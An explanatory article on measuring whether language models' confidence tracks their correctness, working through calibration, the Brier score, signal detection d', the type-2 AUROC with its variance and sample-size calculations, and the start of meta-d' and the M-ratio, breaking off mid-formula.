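# Measuring whether language models' confidence tracks their correctness: AUROC, type-2 signal detection and meta-d'

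## Answers, confidence and the two kinds of sensitivity

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them to answer questions in medicine, law, engineering and everyday life, but a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Getting a confidence rating with each answer partly helps. A clinic, for example, could act on the confident answers and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor, but this works only if confidence is higher when the answer is right.

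Psychologists faced the problem of measuring whether, and how closely, confidence tracks correctness long before computer scientists did. They have asked people for confidence ratings for more than a century, and they call the wider ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. Researchers now apply the word more loosely to language models. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found it used for anything from a model's revision of its own draft to its assessment of its competence from internal representations. The measurement problem concerns only the statistical relation between confidence and correctness, which one can study without settling whether a model has any self-knowledge.

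Researchers use three families of measures for how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness: the area under the type-2 ROC curve; meta-d', which uses the same units as d', a standard measure of perception; and measures of information in bits. These can rank the same models differently, and explaining why requires a few distinctions that are older than language models.

### The answer and the judgement about the answer

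Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three language models one sentence at a time and asked whether it came from speech or writing, and how confident they were in that answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Deciding between speech and writing is the type-1 task, and rating confidence in that decision is the type-2 judgement. Type-1 scoring compares the answer with the sentence's true source, while type-2 scoring compares the confidence rating only with whether the answer was correct.

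Type-1 sensitivity is the model's ability to tell speech from writing. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model could be excellent at telling speech from writing and still have very poor metacognitive sensitivity. Psychologists use the term metacognitive efficiency for metacognitive sensitivity relative to the level that type-1 performance would allow.

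Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 100 errors because every answer has the same value. The second gives each right answer 100% and each wrong one 99%, a pattern Servajean and Servajean use to show how much calibration and metacognitive sensitivity can differ. Its metacognitive sensitivity is perfect, because anyone who notices the pattern can identify every error, even though the answers given 99% confidence are always wrong.

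The second model's fault is also easier for a user to repair. Given a batch of marked answers, the user could learn to read 99% as 0%, which would fix the calibration problem. Relabelling cannot fix the first model, because it gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers.

Some popular scores mix the two properties. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence, written as a probability, and the outcome, written as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. The first model scores 0.090 and the second 0.098, so on this measure they look almost alike. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out an older decomposition that shows what is going on:

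Brier score = O + C − R

O is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on accuracy and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both models. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each confidence value and the proportion correct among the answers given with that confidence. R is the resolution, the variance of the proportion correct across confidence values. For the first model, C and R are both zero. For the second, C is 0.098 and R is 0.09, the maximum at that accuracy, so the two nearly cancel. Computer scientists more often report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error is zero for the first model and 9.9 percentage points for the second, so the first model scores better even though its confidence has no sensitivity.

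Real models tend to show a milder version of both faults. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) plots results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. The model was somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but the two ranges of confidence overlapped a lot, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

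A single overall estimate is enough to judge calibration roughly. In an example from *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a participant who correctly believes she matched 75% of the faces to their names counts as calibrated. But her estimate doesn't show whether she knew which matches were wrong. To find that out, researchers need a confidence rating for every item. Fleming and Lau similarly criticize studies that compare one global self-rating with a test score, because a large discrepancy may come from reluctance to admit poor performance or from being unaware of it.

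### Signal detection theory in a two-choice task

Type-1 sensitivity needs its own measure because accuracy depends both on how well the observer can tell the two kinds of item apart and on how much the observer favors one answer. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s.

Signal detection theory assumes that each item, of kind A or kind B, produces a value on a single axis, where higher values are stronger evidence for B. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) opens with the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The evidence in that example is a recorded score, but usually it is hidden, like the loudness of a faint tone to a listener or the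 familiarity of a word in a memory test. For a language model that must reply with one of two words, the difference between the words' log-probabilities is a natural candidate for the evidence, though the calculation does not require observing it.

Items of the same kind can produce different values. The standard model assumes that the values for A and B follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, which can be set to 1, and that B has the higher mean. The observer answers "B" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed point, the criterion. We can then observe the hit rate (HR), which is the share of B items answered "B", and the false-alarm rate (FAR), which is the share of A items answered "B". Treating B rather than A as the signal is a convention.

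From these two proportions one can recover the geometry. Put the mean of A at 0, the mean of B at d', and the criterion at k. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The false-alarm rate is the part of the A curve above k, which means z(FAR) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the B curve above k, which means z(HR) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

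d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

Averaging the two and changing the sign gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −0.5 [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The sensitivity d' is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and it is zero for an observer who cannot tell the two kinds apart. The bias c is negative for an observer who leans towards "B". In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the hit rate is 0.9332 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3085. Their z-values are 1.5 and −0.5, which give a d' of 2.00 and a c of −0.50.

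An observer with a d' of 1.68 and no bias gets 80% right on an even mix of A and B. If the criterion moves half a standard deviation towards B, the observer becomes reluctant to answer "B". Hits fall to 63%, false alarms to 9%, and accuracy to 77%. The observer's d' is still 1.68 and only the willingness to answer "B" has changed, but someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the observer had become slightly worse at the task.

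Language models show such shifts too. In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer in all three tasks: c was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. In theory, d' should not have changed. It mostly didn't, but 4 of the 27 comparisons showed a clear change. The largest was a relative difference of 41%, for GPT-5 on a task of spotting a deleted "the". The separation between sensitivity and bias is therefore a good approximation for these models, but not exact.

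d' also depends on the two assumptions about the curves. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. If either assumption fails, d' will change with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. A table of "A" and "B" answers alone cannot reveal this failure, but graded ratings can, because each step on the rating scale acts as a further criterion and supplies another pair of rates to check against the model.

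A simpler problem arises when a model hardly ever errs on an easy test. A hit rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z-value, so the usual fixes adjust the counts slightly. One of them adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. A model that makes no errors then gets a d' of about 5.2 on 100 items of each kind and about 6.6 on 1,000, so the figure mostly reflects the length of the test.

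The terms "hit" and "false alarm" are also used for confidence, where they can mislead. A type-2 hit is high confidence in a correct answer, and a type-2 false alarm is high confidence in an incorrect one. The correct answer can be either "A" for an A item or "B" for a B item, as the side-by-side tables in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* show.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

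A human subject reports confidence by pressing a key or naming a number. Researchers can get a confidence value from a language model in many ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, most of them variations on a few ideas. Of the 27, 11 needed only the model's output and 16 needed access to quantities inside the model.

**Token probability.** A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence as it stands. For a longer answer one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. This penalises length: an answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each comes out at 0.35,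 a one-token answer at 0.9. The length-normalised log-probability corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, L:

(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Converted back from logarithms, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Averaging can, however, hide a low probability on the one token that decides whether the answer is right. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, say the year in a sentence about a treaty, has a probability of 0.3, the normalised value is still 0.88.

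**Verbalised confidence** is the confidence a model states when the researcher asks for it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sends a follow-up message after each answer requesting only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and discards replies from which its software cannot extract a valid number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question again with its full earlier response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides by 100. Some researchers have the model reason step by step before it gives the number. Verbalised confidence is the only kind that ordinary chatbot users normally see. It can also be nearly constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, with a minimal prompt, small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

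**Agreement among repeated samples.** A model can produce different answers to the same question if the software draws each token at random according to its probability. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw several independent answers and use the fraction that match a given answer as the confidence in it. If 14 out of 20 match, the confidence is 0.70. The method works with closed commercial models, but it requires generating many answers instead of one and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Steyvers and Peters note that it resembles a 2012 theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers they mentally generate agree.

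**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to "True" when a separate query shows it the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is correct, "True" or "False". The researcher uses this probability regardless of which word the model writes. Papers calculate it differently. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the probability of the "True" option undivided. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) first pools the variants of each word, with capitals or a leading space, and then compares the two pools. If a model gives 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", the first method yields 0.75 and the second 0.60. The probability left for other tokens varies between questions, so the methods can also rank answers differently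 by confidence.

**A trained probe.** A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A researcher can collect the hidden states for a few thousand answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark. The classifier's output for a new answer is the confidence. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) lists several such methods, which differ mainly in whether they read the final layer at the first token, the final layer at the last token, or every layer. All of them require access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers. Probes can find information that the model's words leave out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes that separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with type-2 areas of 0.6 to 0.8 where 0.5 is chance, on the same items where the stated confidence was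 close to useless. It is less clear whether to credit that information to the model or to the classifier.

Different sources can give different levels of confidence in the same answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which stated confidence was less informative than confidence inferred from token probabilities or repeated sampling. Steyvers and Peters likewise write that token-based confidence tends to have greater metacognitive sensitivity. Their claim rests on a 2024 study, so it may not hold for current models. Because a metacognitive sensitivity score depends on how confidence is measured as well as on the model, two researchers can correctly report different scores for the same model.

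### One table of answers

The measures differ mainly in what they do with the same data, so an example dataset makes them easier to compare. Suppose a model classifies 2,000 items, 1,000 of kind A and 1,000 of kind B, such as negative and positive film reviews. Each answer has a confidence level of high, medium or low. These levels could be the model's own words or three bands of a number from any of the sources above.

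| True kind | Model's answer | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (correct) | 302 | 293 | 205 | 800 |
| A | B (wrong) | 26 | 73 | 101 | 200 |
| B | B (correct) | 302 | 293 | 205 | 800 |
| B | A (wrong) | 26 | 73 | 101 | 200 |
| All items | | 656 | 732 | 612 | 2,000 |

The type-1 part takes only the last column. Of the 1,000 B items, 800 get the answer "B", so HR = 0.80. Of the 1,000 A items, 200 get the answer "B", so FAR = 0.20. The corresponding z-values are 0.84 and −0.84, and therefore

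d' = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.84) = 0

The two evidence curves lie 1.68 standard deviations apart, and the criterion is set exactly halfway between them to exclude response bias. Calibration can't be measured here either, because "high", "medium" and "low" are ordered categories, not probabilities, and can't be compared with the proportion correct until each is assigned a percentage.

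The confidence columns show that 604 of the 656 high-confidence answers are correct, compared with only 410 of the 612 low-confidence answers. The calculation of d' doesn't use these confidence labels. Shuffling them at random among the 2,000 answers would destroy any relation between confidence and correctness, but the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the d' of 1.68 would stay the same.

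## The case for the area under the ROC curve

Sorting the 2,000 film-review answers from high to low confidence puts most of the errors towards the bottom. Of the 400 wrong answers, 202 have low confidence and only 52 have high confidence. Many researchers think a measure of metacognitive sensitivity should describe only this order, meaning how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one. The area under the type-2 ROC curve, or type-2 AUROC, measures this. For these answers it is 0.669, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect order.

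Radar engineers developed the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve during the Second World War. In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types. The type-1 curve shows how well an observer tells signals from noise, and the type-2 curve shows how well the observer's ratings separate their correct responses from their incorrect ones. Psychologists later used the area under the type-2 curve to score individual people. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* used it to measure each participant's metacognitive ability. Participants judged the contrast or the orientation of striped patterns while a procedure adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time.

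*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) applied AUROC to Anthropic language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each model gave the probability that its own answer to a trivia question, arithmetic problem or programming task was correct. Putting more worked examples in the prompt seemed to help mainly by improving calibration rather than AUROC, which was an early reason to measure ranking separately. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) treated calibration and ranking as separate tasks, "confidence calibration" and "failure prediction", and scored the second with AUROC. Five models stated their confidence on eight datasets, and their average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance, to 0.627 for GPT-4.

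Those models are old now, but the measure is still in wide use. Even Servajean and Servajean, who object that the area depends on d', call it widely used. Steyvers and Peters report an area of 0.778 for the overconfident GPT-3.5 results they plot. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* uses areas to check whether extra training improves a model's confidence. One of its two AUC measures rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, after training on questions from the same set. Training on maths problems or trivia raised it only to 0.59.

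### From a cut to an area

The calculation ignores whether the model answered "A" or "B" and needs only two rows of counts.

| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 604 | 586 | 410 | 1,600 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 146 | 202 | 400 |

The first step is to choose a cut and treat every answer at or above it as confident. With the cut at "high", 604 of the 1,600 correct answers are confident, a type-2 hit rate of 0.378, and 52 of the 400 wrong answers are confident, a type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.130. With the cut at "medium", 1,190 correct answers and 198 wrong ones are confident, and the rates rise to 0.744 and 0.495. With the cut at "low", every answer is confident and both rates are 1. A cut above "high" leaves no confident answers, so both rates are 0. The human study *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* varies the cut in the same way on a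 four-level scale.

Plotting the false-alarm rate across and the hit rate upwards gives four points: (0, 0), (0.130, 0.378), (0.495, 0.744) and (1, 1). Straight lines join them, and the region under each line is a trapezoid whose area is its width times its average height:

0.130 × (0 + 0.378) / 2 = 0.0245

0.365 × (0.378 + 0.744) / 2 = 0.2046

0.505 × (0.744 + 1) / 2 = 0.4403

The three add up to 0.669. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, both rates would rise equally, so the points would lie on the diagonal and the area below it would be 0.5. Some authors score this case as 0 instead. *Relating Pupil Dilation and Metacognitive Confidence during Auditory Decision-Making* counts only the area between the diagonal and the curve, so the same data would score 0.169. *Does interaction matter?* also computes that area, but then adds the 0.5 below the diagonal.

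One can also get the same number without drawing anything. Pairing each of the 1,600 correct answers with each of the 400 wrong ones makes 640,000 pairs, which fall into nine blocks:

| | Wrong, high (52) | Wrong, medium (146) | Wrong, low (202) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high (604) | 31,408 tied | 88,184 correct higher | 122,008 correct higher |
| Correct, medium (586) | 30,472 wrong higher | 85,556 tied | 118,372 correct higher |
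| Correct, low (410) | 21,320 wrong higher | 59,860 wrong higher | 82,820 tied |

The correct answer has the higher confidence in 328,564 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 111,652, and 199,784 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives

(328,564 + ½ × 199,784) / 640,000 = 0.669

The two methods agree because the square that holds the curve can be divided into cells, one for each pair of a wrong and a correct answer. Each wrong answer is a thin column and each correct answer is a thin row, both in order of falling confidence from the bottom-left corner. The cells where the correct answer has higher confidence lie below the curve, and the cells where the wrong answer has higher confidence lie above it. Tied pairs form rectangular blocks, which the sloping lines of the curve cut in half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area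 under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They also noted that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

The rule for ties matters a lot when the confidence scale has few levels. Almost a third of the pairs in the example are ties, so the score would be 0.51 if ties counted for nothing and 0.83 if they counted in full.

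### Why a ranking might be enough

The area requires few assumptions about how confidence is generated. Hanley and McNeil stress that the link between the area and the chance of a correct ranking holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* uses the area instead of meta-d' because it requires fewer assumptions. The argument is at least as strong for language models, because there is no agreed account of how a model arrives at "85%", and it may do so differently from one prompt to the next.

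The area under the curve also doesn't require a choice between two alternatives. Each answer only has to be marked right or wrong, so the same calculation works for a film review, a four-option exam question, a date or a computer program. Kadavath and colleagues could therefore use it on both trivia and code. There is no similarly ready-made version of d' for a question with thousands of possible answers.

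Users of the area under the ROC curve also value that it depends only on the order of the confidence values, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Researchers can compare how well log-probabilities, a probe's outputs and percentages written by the model perform without converting them to a common scale. The confidence values can even be the words "high", "medium" and "low".

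The result is also easy to explain. An area of 0.669 means that if someone is given one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers, each drawn at random, and chooses the one with higher confidence, tossing a coin for ties, they will pick the right answer about 67 times in 100.

The chance level stays at 0.5 whatever the accuracy, which isn't true of every ranking score. Xiong and colleagues also reported the area under a precision-recall curve, a score whose chance level is the share of the class it looks for. GPT-3 averaged 54.7% on the version aimed at wrong answers, well above GPT-4's 34.2%, although GPT-4's confidence separated right from wrong better. GPT-3 scored higher there mainly because it made more mistakes. (A fixed chance level does not by itself make type-2 areas comparable between models of different accuracy, which is the objection that Servajean and Servajean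 raise.)

### What calibration error and the Brier score add

The area and the two common calibration scores differ in what they take from each answer:

Area = P(right answer higher) + ½ P(equal)

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |proportion correct − mean confidence| in each bin b

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the outcome is 1 or 0. The last two formulas need a percentage for each confidence level in the film-review answers. Accuracy is 92% for the high-confidence answers, 80% for medium and 67% for low. The table shows the scores for those percentages and for two other sets of percentages.

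| Percentages for high, medium and low | Area | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92, 80, 67 | 0.669 | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| 99, 98, 97 | 0.669 | 0.180 | 0.191 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.160 |

The answers are in the same order in the first two rows, so a user who accepts the most confident answers first would accept the same ones. In the third row, every answer has the same confidence, as with the earlier model that always gave 90%, yet this row ties for the best calibration error and beats the second row on the Brier score.

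Real models produce the third pattern. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It got 93.6% right and gave every answer 100% confidence. The gap between those percentages is a calibration error of 0.064, which the researchers called near-optimal. But because every answer had the same confidence, every pair of a right and a wrong answer was tied, and the area was 0.5. More generally, when the researchers changed the prompts, calibration error often fell because accuracy rose towards the models' constant high confidence, while the areas stayed close to chance.

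People who use AUROC reply that relabelling the confidence values can repair bad calibration, as with the model that gave only 100% and 99%. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. The adjustment divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. When questions have two options, this can't change the order of the confidence values, and with more options it can swap only some of them.

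This argument works for metacognitive sensitivity, but calibration still matters. Someone who receives a single answer marked "90%", with no others to rank it against, needs that 90% to be accurate. Correcting miscalibrated confidence also requires graded answers to similar questions, which that person may not have. Kadavath and colleagues themselves used the Brier score where they saw a trade-off between the best area and the best calibration. The defensible claim is therefore that a ranking is enough to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and that calibration should be reported separately.

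### What the area takes for granted

The area is reliable only if answers are marked accurately. A faulty answer key marks some correct answers as wrong, which distorts the area most for accurate models. Suppose a model gets 1,900 of 2,000 questions right, its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and the key mismarks 2% of the answers at random. The key would mark 38 right answers as wrong and 2 wrong answers as right. Of the 136 answers marked wrong, 28% would be correct, most with high confidence. The area would be about 0.86 instead of 1. At 80% accuracy, the same rate of mismarking would lower it only to about 0.96.

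Some tasks have no clear answer key. In the human study *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, participants said whether a picture felt pleasant, and the researchers marked answers wrong if they differed from the picture's published rating. Someone who confidently reported a real dislike of a picture rated pleasant would lower the area. Xiong and colleagues used only questions with a single correct answer and left tasks such as summarising for later work. The area can also be computed for summaries, but it would measure how well confidence tracks the grader's judgments.

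The rule's other weak point is how it scores ties. A tie gets half a point, the average for a coin toss, so equal confidence counts as complete ignorance about which answer is better. That's sometimes fair, but two answers can also tie because the scale has too few levels to separate them.

Merging two levels of the film-review example shows how much this can cost. If "high" and "medium" become one level, the counts are 1,190 and 410 for the correct answers, and 198 and 202 for the wrong ones. The curve has a single point between the corners, at (0.495, 0.744), and the area is

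(1 + 0.744 − 0.495) / 2 = 0.624

The merger doesn't change the model, its answers or whatever evidence lay behind them. It creates ties from 88,184 pairs in which the correct answer was rated higher and 30,472 in which the wrong answer was, for a net loss of 0.045 in the area. Merging "medium" with "low" instead would also give 0.624. A merger raises the area only when the higher of the two levels has proportionally more errors than the lower.

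A long scale alone does not solve this, because a model that writes numbers from 0 to 100 may use only a few of them, and researchers often pool levels. *Relating Pupil Dilation and Metacognitive Confidence during Auditory Decision-Making* sorts each person's ratings into five equal groups before drawing the curve. *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* cuts a 1-to-100 scale every five points. Areas from studies with different cuts are therefore not strictly comparable. For models, the simplest precaution is to compute the area from the unrounded values and report the share of tied pairs alongside it.

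One can also fit a smooth curve to estimate the area a finer scale would have given. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The trapezoidal rule gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted on the assumption of two normal distributions gave 0.911. The trapezoidal area tends to be too low when a reader's suspicion varies continuously. But fitting a smooth curve brings back the distributional assumption that users of the area wanted to avoid.

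### How many errors a test needs

An area computed from 2,000 answers is an estimate, and another 2,000 would give a slightly different one. The bootstrap is the most flexible way to put a confidence interval around it. A program draws 2,000 answers at random from the original 2,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the area. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some answers belong together, such as the answers to five questions about the same passage, the program should draw the whole group at once, because otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

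DeLong's method gets there without repeated draws. It comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, whose 1988 approach, as the software manual NCSS's *ROC Curves Old Version* notes, does not depend on normal distributions. The method first gives every correct answer a score, the share of wrong answers below it with ties counted half. In the example this is 0.935 for a high answer, 0.688 for a medium one and 0.253 for a low one. It then gives every wrong answer the share of correct answers above it, which is 0.189, 0.561 and 0.872. Both sets of scores average 0.669. Their variances are 0.0713 and 0.0552, and each is divided by the number of answers in its group:

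Variance of the area = 0.0713 / 1,600 + 0.0552 / 400 = 0.00018

The square root, 0.0135, is the standard error, and the 95% interval runs from 0.643 to 0.696.

About three quarters of that variance comes from the 400 wrong answers, because there are fewer of them. The imbalance gets worse as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 2,000 questions, and its right and wrong answers are spread over the three levels in the same proportions as before. It makes 100 errors, and the standard error rises to 0.024. Adding more correct answers barely helps, since even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 0.0235. The test would need about 6,500 questions to regain the original precision. On a test of 200 questions, the model would make ten errors and the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.82, or from nearly useless to very good.

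Before collecting any data, one can plan with a formula from Hanley and McNeil that needs only the expected area A, the number of correct answers n₁ and the number of wrong answers n₀:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both rank above one random wrong answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random correct answer ranks above two random wrong ones. The approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) work well enough for planning. For the film-review answers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0139, close to DeLong's 0.0135. Hanley and McNeil also calculated that a researcher needs 176 cases of each kind for each curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.900. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 3,500 questions to make 176 errors, although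 somewhat fewer questions would be enough because there would be many more than 176 correct answers.

Those figures assume that each curve comes from a separate set of cases. Researchers usually give two models the same questions, and a paired analysis can then detect smaller differences. The paired version of DeLong's method suits comparisons of two confidence sources for the same answers, such as a model's stated percentage and its token probability. But two different models get different questions wrong, so their groups of right and wrong answers don't match. Researchers can handle this by bootstrapping the questions and recomputing both areas for each resample.

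A very large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 sentences for two of their tasks and 20,000 for the third, where the models' d' was above 3 and errors were scarce. They called a difference between two areas negligible only if its whole 95% interval lay within 0.05 of zero. The 200-question test with ten errors is far too small to meet that standard, since its interval extends 0.15 on either side for a single model.

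## The case for meta-d' and the M-ratio

The film-review model's type-2 area is 0.669, but that number alone doesn't show how well the model uses its evidence, because the area also depends on how hard the reviews are to classify. When they are hard, the evidence for most answers is weak, and even an observer who uses all of it will make many errors that look just like correct answers. Errors are easy to pick out when the reviews are easy, because most correct answers then rest on strong evidence and the few errors lie close to the criterion. People who prefer meta-d' therefore compare a model's confidence with the best confidence that its performance on the type-1 task allows.

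*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compares people's metacognition across four tasks. The researchers had preregistered the type-2 area as their measure, but replaced it with the ratio of meta-d' to d' because performance varied between tasks and between people. Servajean and Servajean call meta-d' the gold standard in psychology and neuroscience, and want researchers to use it for AI systems whenever possible.

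### What an ideal observer can achieve

In 2003 Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore worked out what the signal detection model of the answers implies for confidence. The calculation is simplest for an ideal observer with no response bias. Zero is the midpoint between the two evidence curves, so the mean of A is −d'/2 and the mean of B is d'/2. The observer answers "B" when the evidence is above zero. It is highly confident in "B" when the evidence is above a higher cutoff, t, and in "A" when the evidence is below −t.

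Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Among the B items, a share Φ(d'/2) lies above zero and gets the correct answer, and a share 1 − Φ(t − d'/2) lies above t and gets the correct answer with high confidence. Dividing the second share by the first gives the type-2 hit rate:

H₂ = [1 − Φ(t − d'/2)] / Φ(d'/2)

The A items above zero are the wrong "B" answers, and the same division gives the type-2 false-alarm rate:

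F₂ = [1 − Φ(t + d'/2)] / Φ(−d'/2)

The "A" answers have the same two rates by symmetry. Raising t from zero traces the whole type-2 ROC. Its shape depends only on d', so type-1 sensitivity determines the area under the curve for an unbiased ideal observer.

| d' | Accuracy | Ideal observer's type-2 area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly, and their areas differ only because the task is easier for some than for others. An area of 0.75 would be below the ideal for a model with a d' of 2 and above it for a model with a d' of 1.

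The ideal area also depends on the type-1 criterion. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, found that it is largest when the criterion is so extreme that the observer gives almost every item the same answer. With a d' of 1, the area then approaches 0.76, the area under the type-1 ROC. An observer who always answers "A" is correct only on A items, so using confidence to separate correct answers from errors is the same task as separating A items from B items. On an even mix, this observer would be right only half the time but would have a larger type-2 area than an unbiased ideal observer with the same d'.

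### Why the ordinary d' formula fails for confidence

The obvious way to get a measure of confidence in the style of d' is to put the type-2 rates into the same formula:

type-2 d' = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

For the film reviews, the cut at "medium" gives z(0.744) − z(0.495) = 0.67, and the cut at "high" gives z(0.378) − z(0.130) = 0.81. The result changes with the cut because the formula assumes that the evidence for correct answers and the evidence for wrong answers each follow a normal curve, which is not true under the signal detection model. In that model, the evidence for correct "B" answers follows only the part of a normal curve above the criterion, and the evidence for wrong ones follows the tail of another.

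Even an ideal observer gets inconsistent type-2 d' scores. With a d' of 1.68 and the same two false-alarm rates, it would score 0.92 at the first cut and 1.12 at the second. Barrett and colleagues varied the criteria of an ideal observer with a d' of 1 and found values of 0.40 and 0.95 while keeping all the rates between 5% and 95%. More extreme criteria could make type-2 d' negative or larger than d' itself. When the type-1 criterion was at the midpoint, the observer could raise its score by almost never being confident. Type-2 d', which is a different quantity from meta-d', is therefore a poor measure of metacognitive sensitivity.

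### From confidence ratings to meta-d'

Galvin and colleagues' calculation goes from d' to the confidence ratings of an ideal observer. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed the reverse, which is to start from the ratings someone actually gave and look for the d' at which an ideal observer would have produced them. This value, called meta-d', has the same units as d', so dividing it by d' gives the M-ratio, the usual index of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means confidence tracks correctness as well as the model of the task predicts, and a lower ratio means it tracks correctness less well.

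Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the full four-step procedure in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*.

1. Count the answers for every combination of true kind, answer and confidence level. The documentation of one Python version, Embodied Computation Group's *metadpy.mle.metad*, lists the counts from the most confident "A" to the most confident "B". The film-review counts are 302, 293, 205, 101, 73, 26 for the A items and 26, 73, 101, 205, 293, 302 for the B items.
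2. Calculate d' and c from the answers alone, and divide c by d' to get the relative criterion, c'.
3. Choose a trial value of meta-d' and trial positions for the confidence criteria. Put the type-1 criterion at meta-d' × c' and calculate how often an ideal observer would use each confidence level.
4. Adjust the trial values until the observed counts are as probable as possible.

The third step takes each combination of true kind and answer separately. Write m for the trial meta-d'. For correct "B" answers, the probability of a confidence level whose criteria are t₁ and t₂ is

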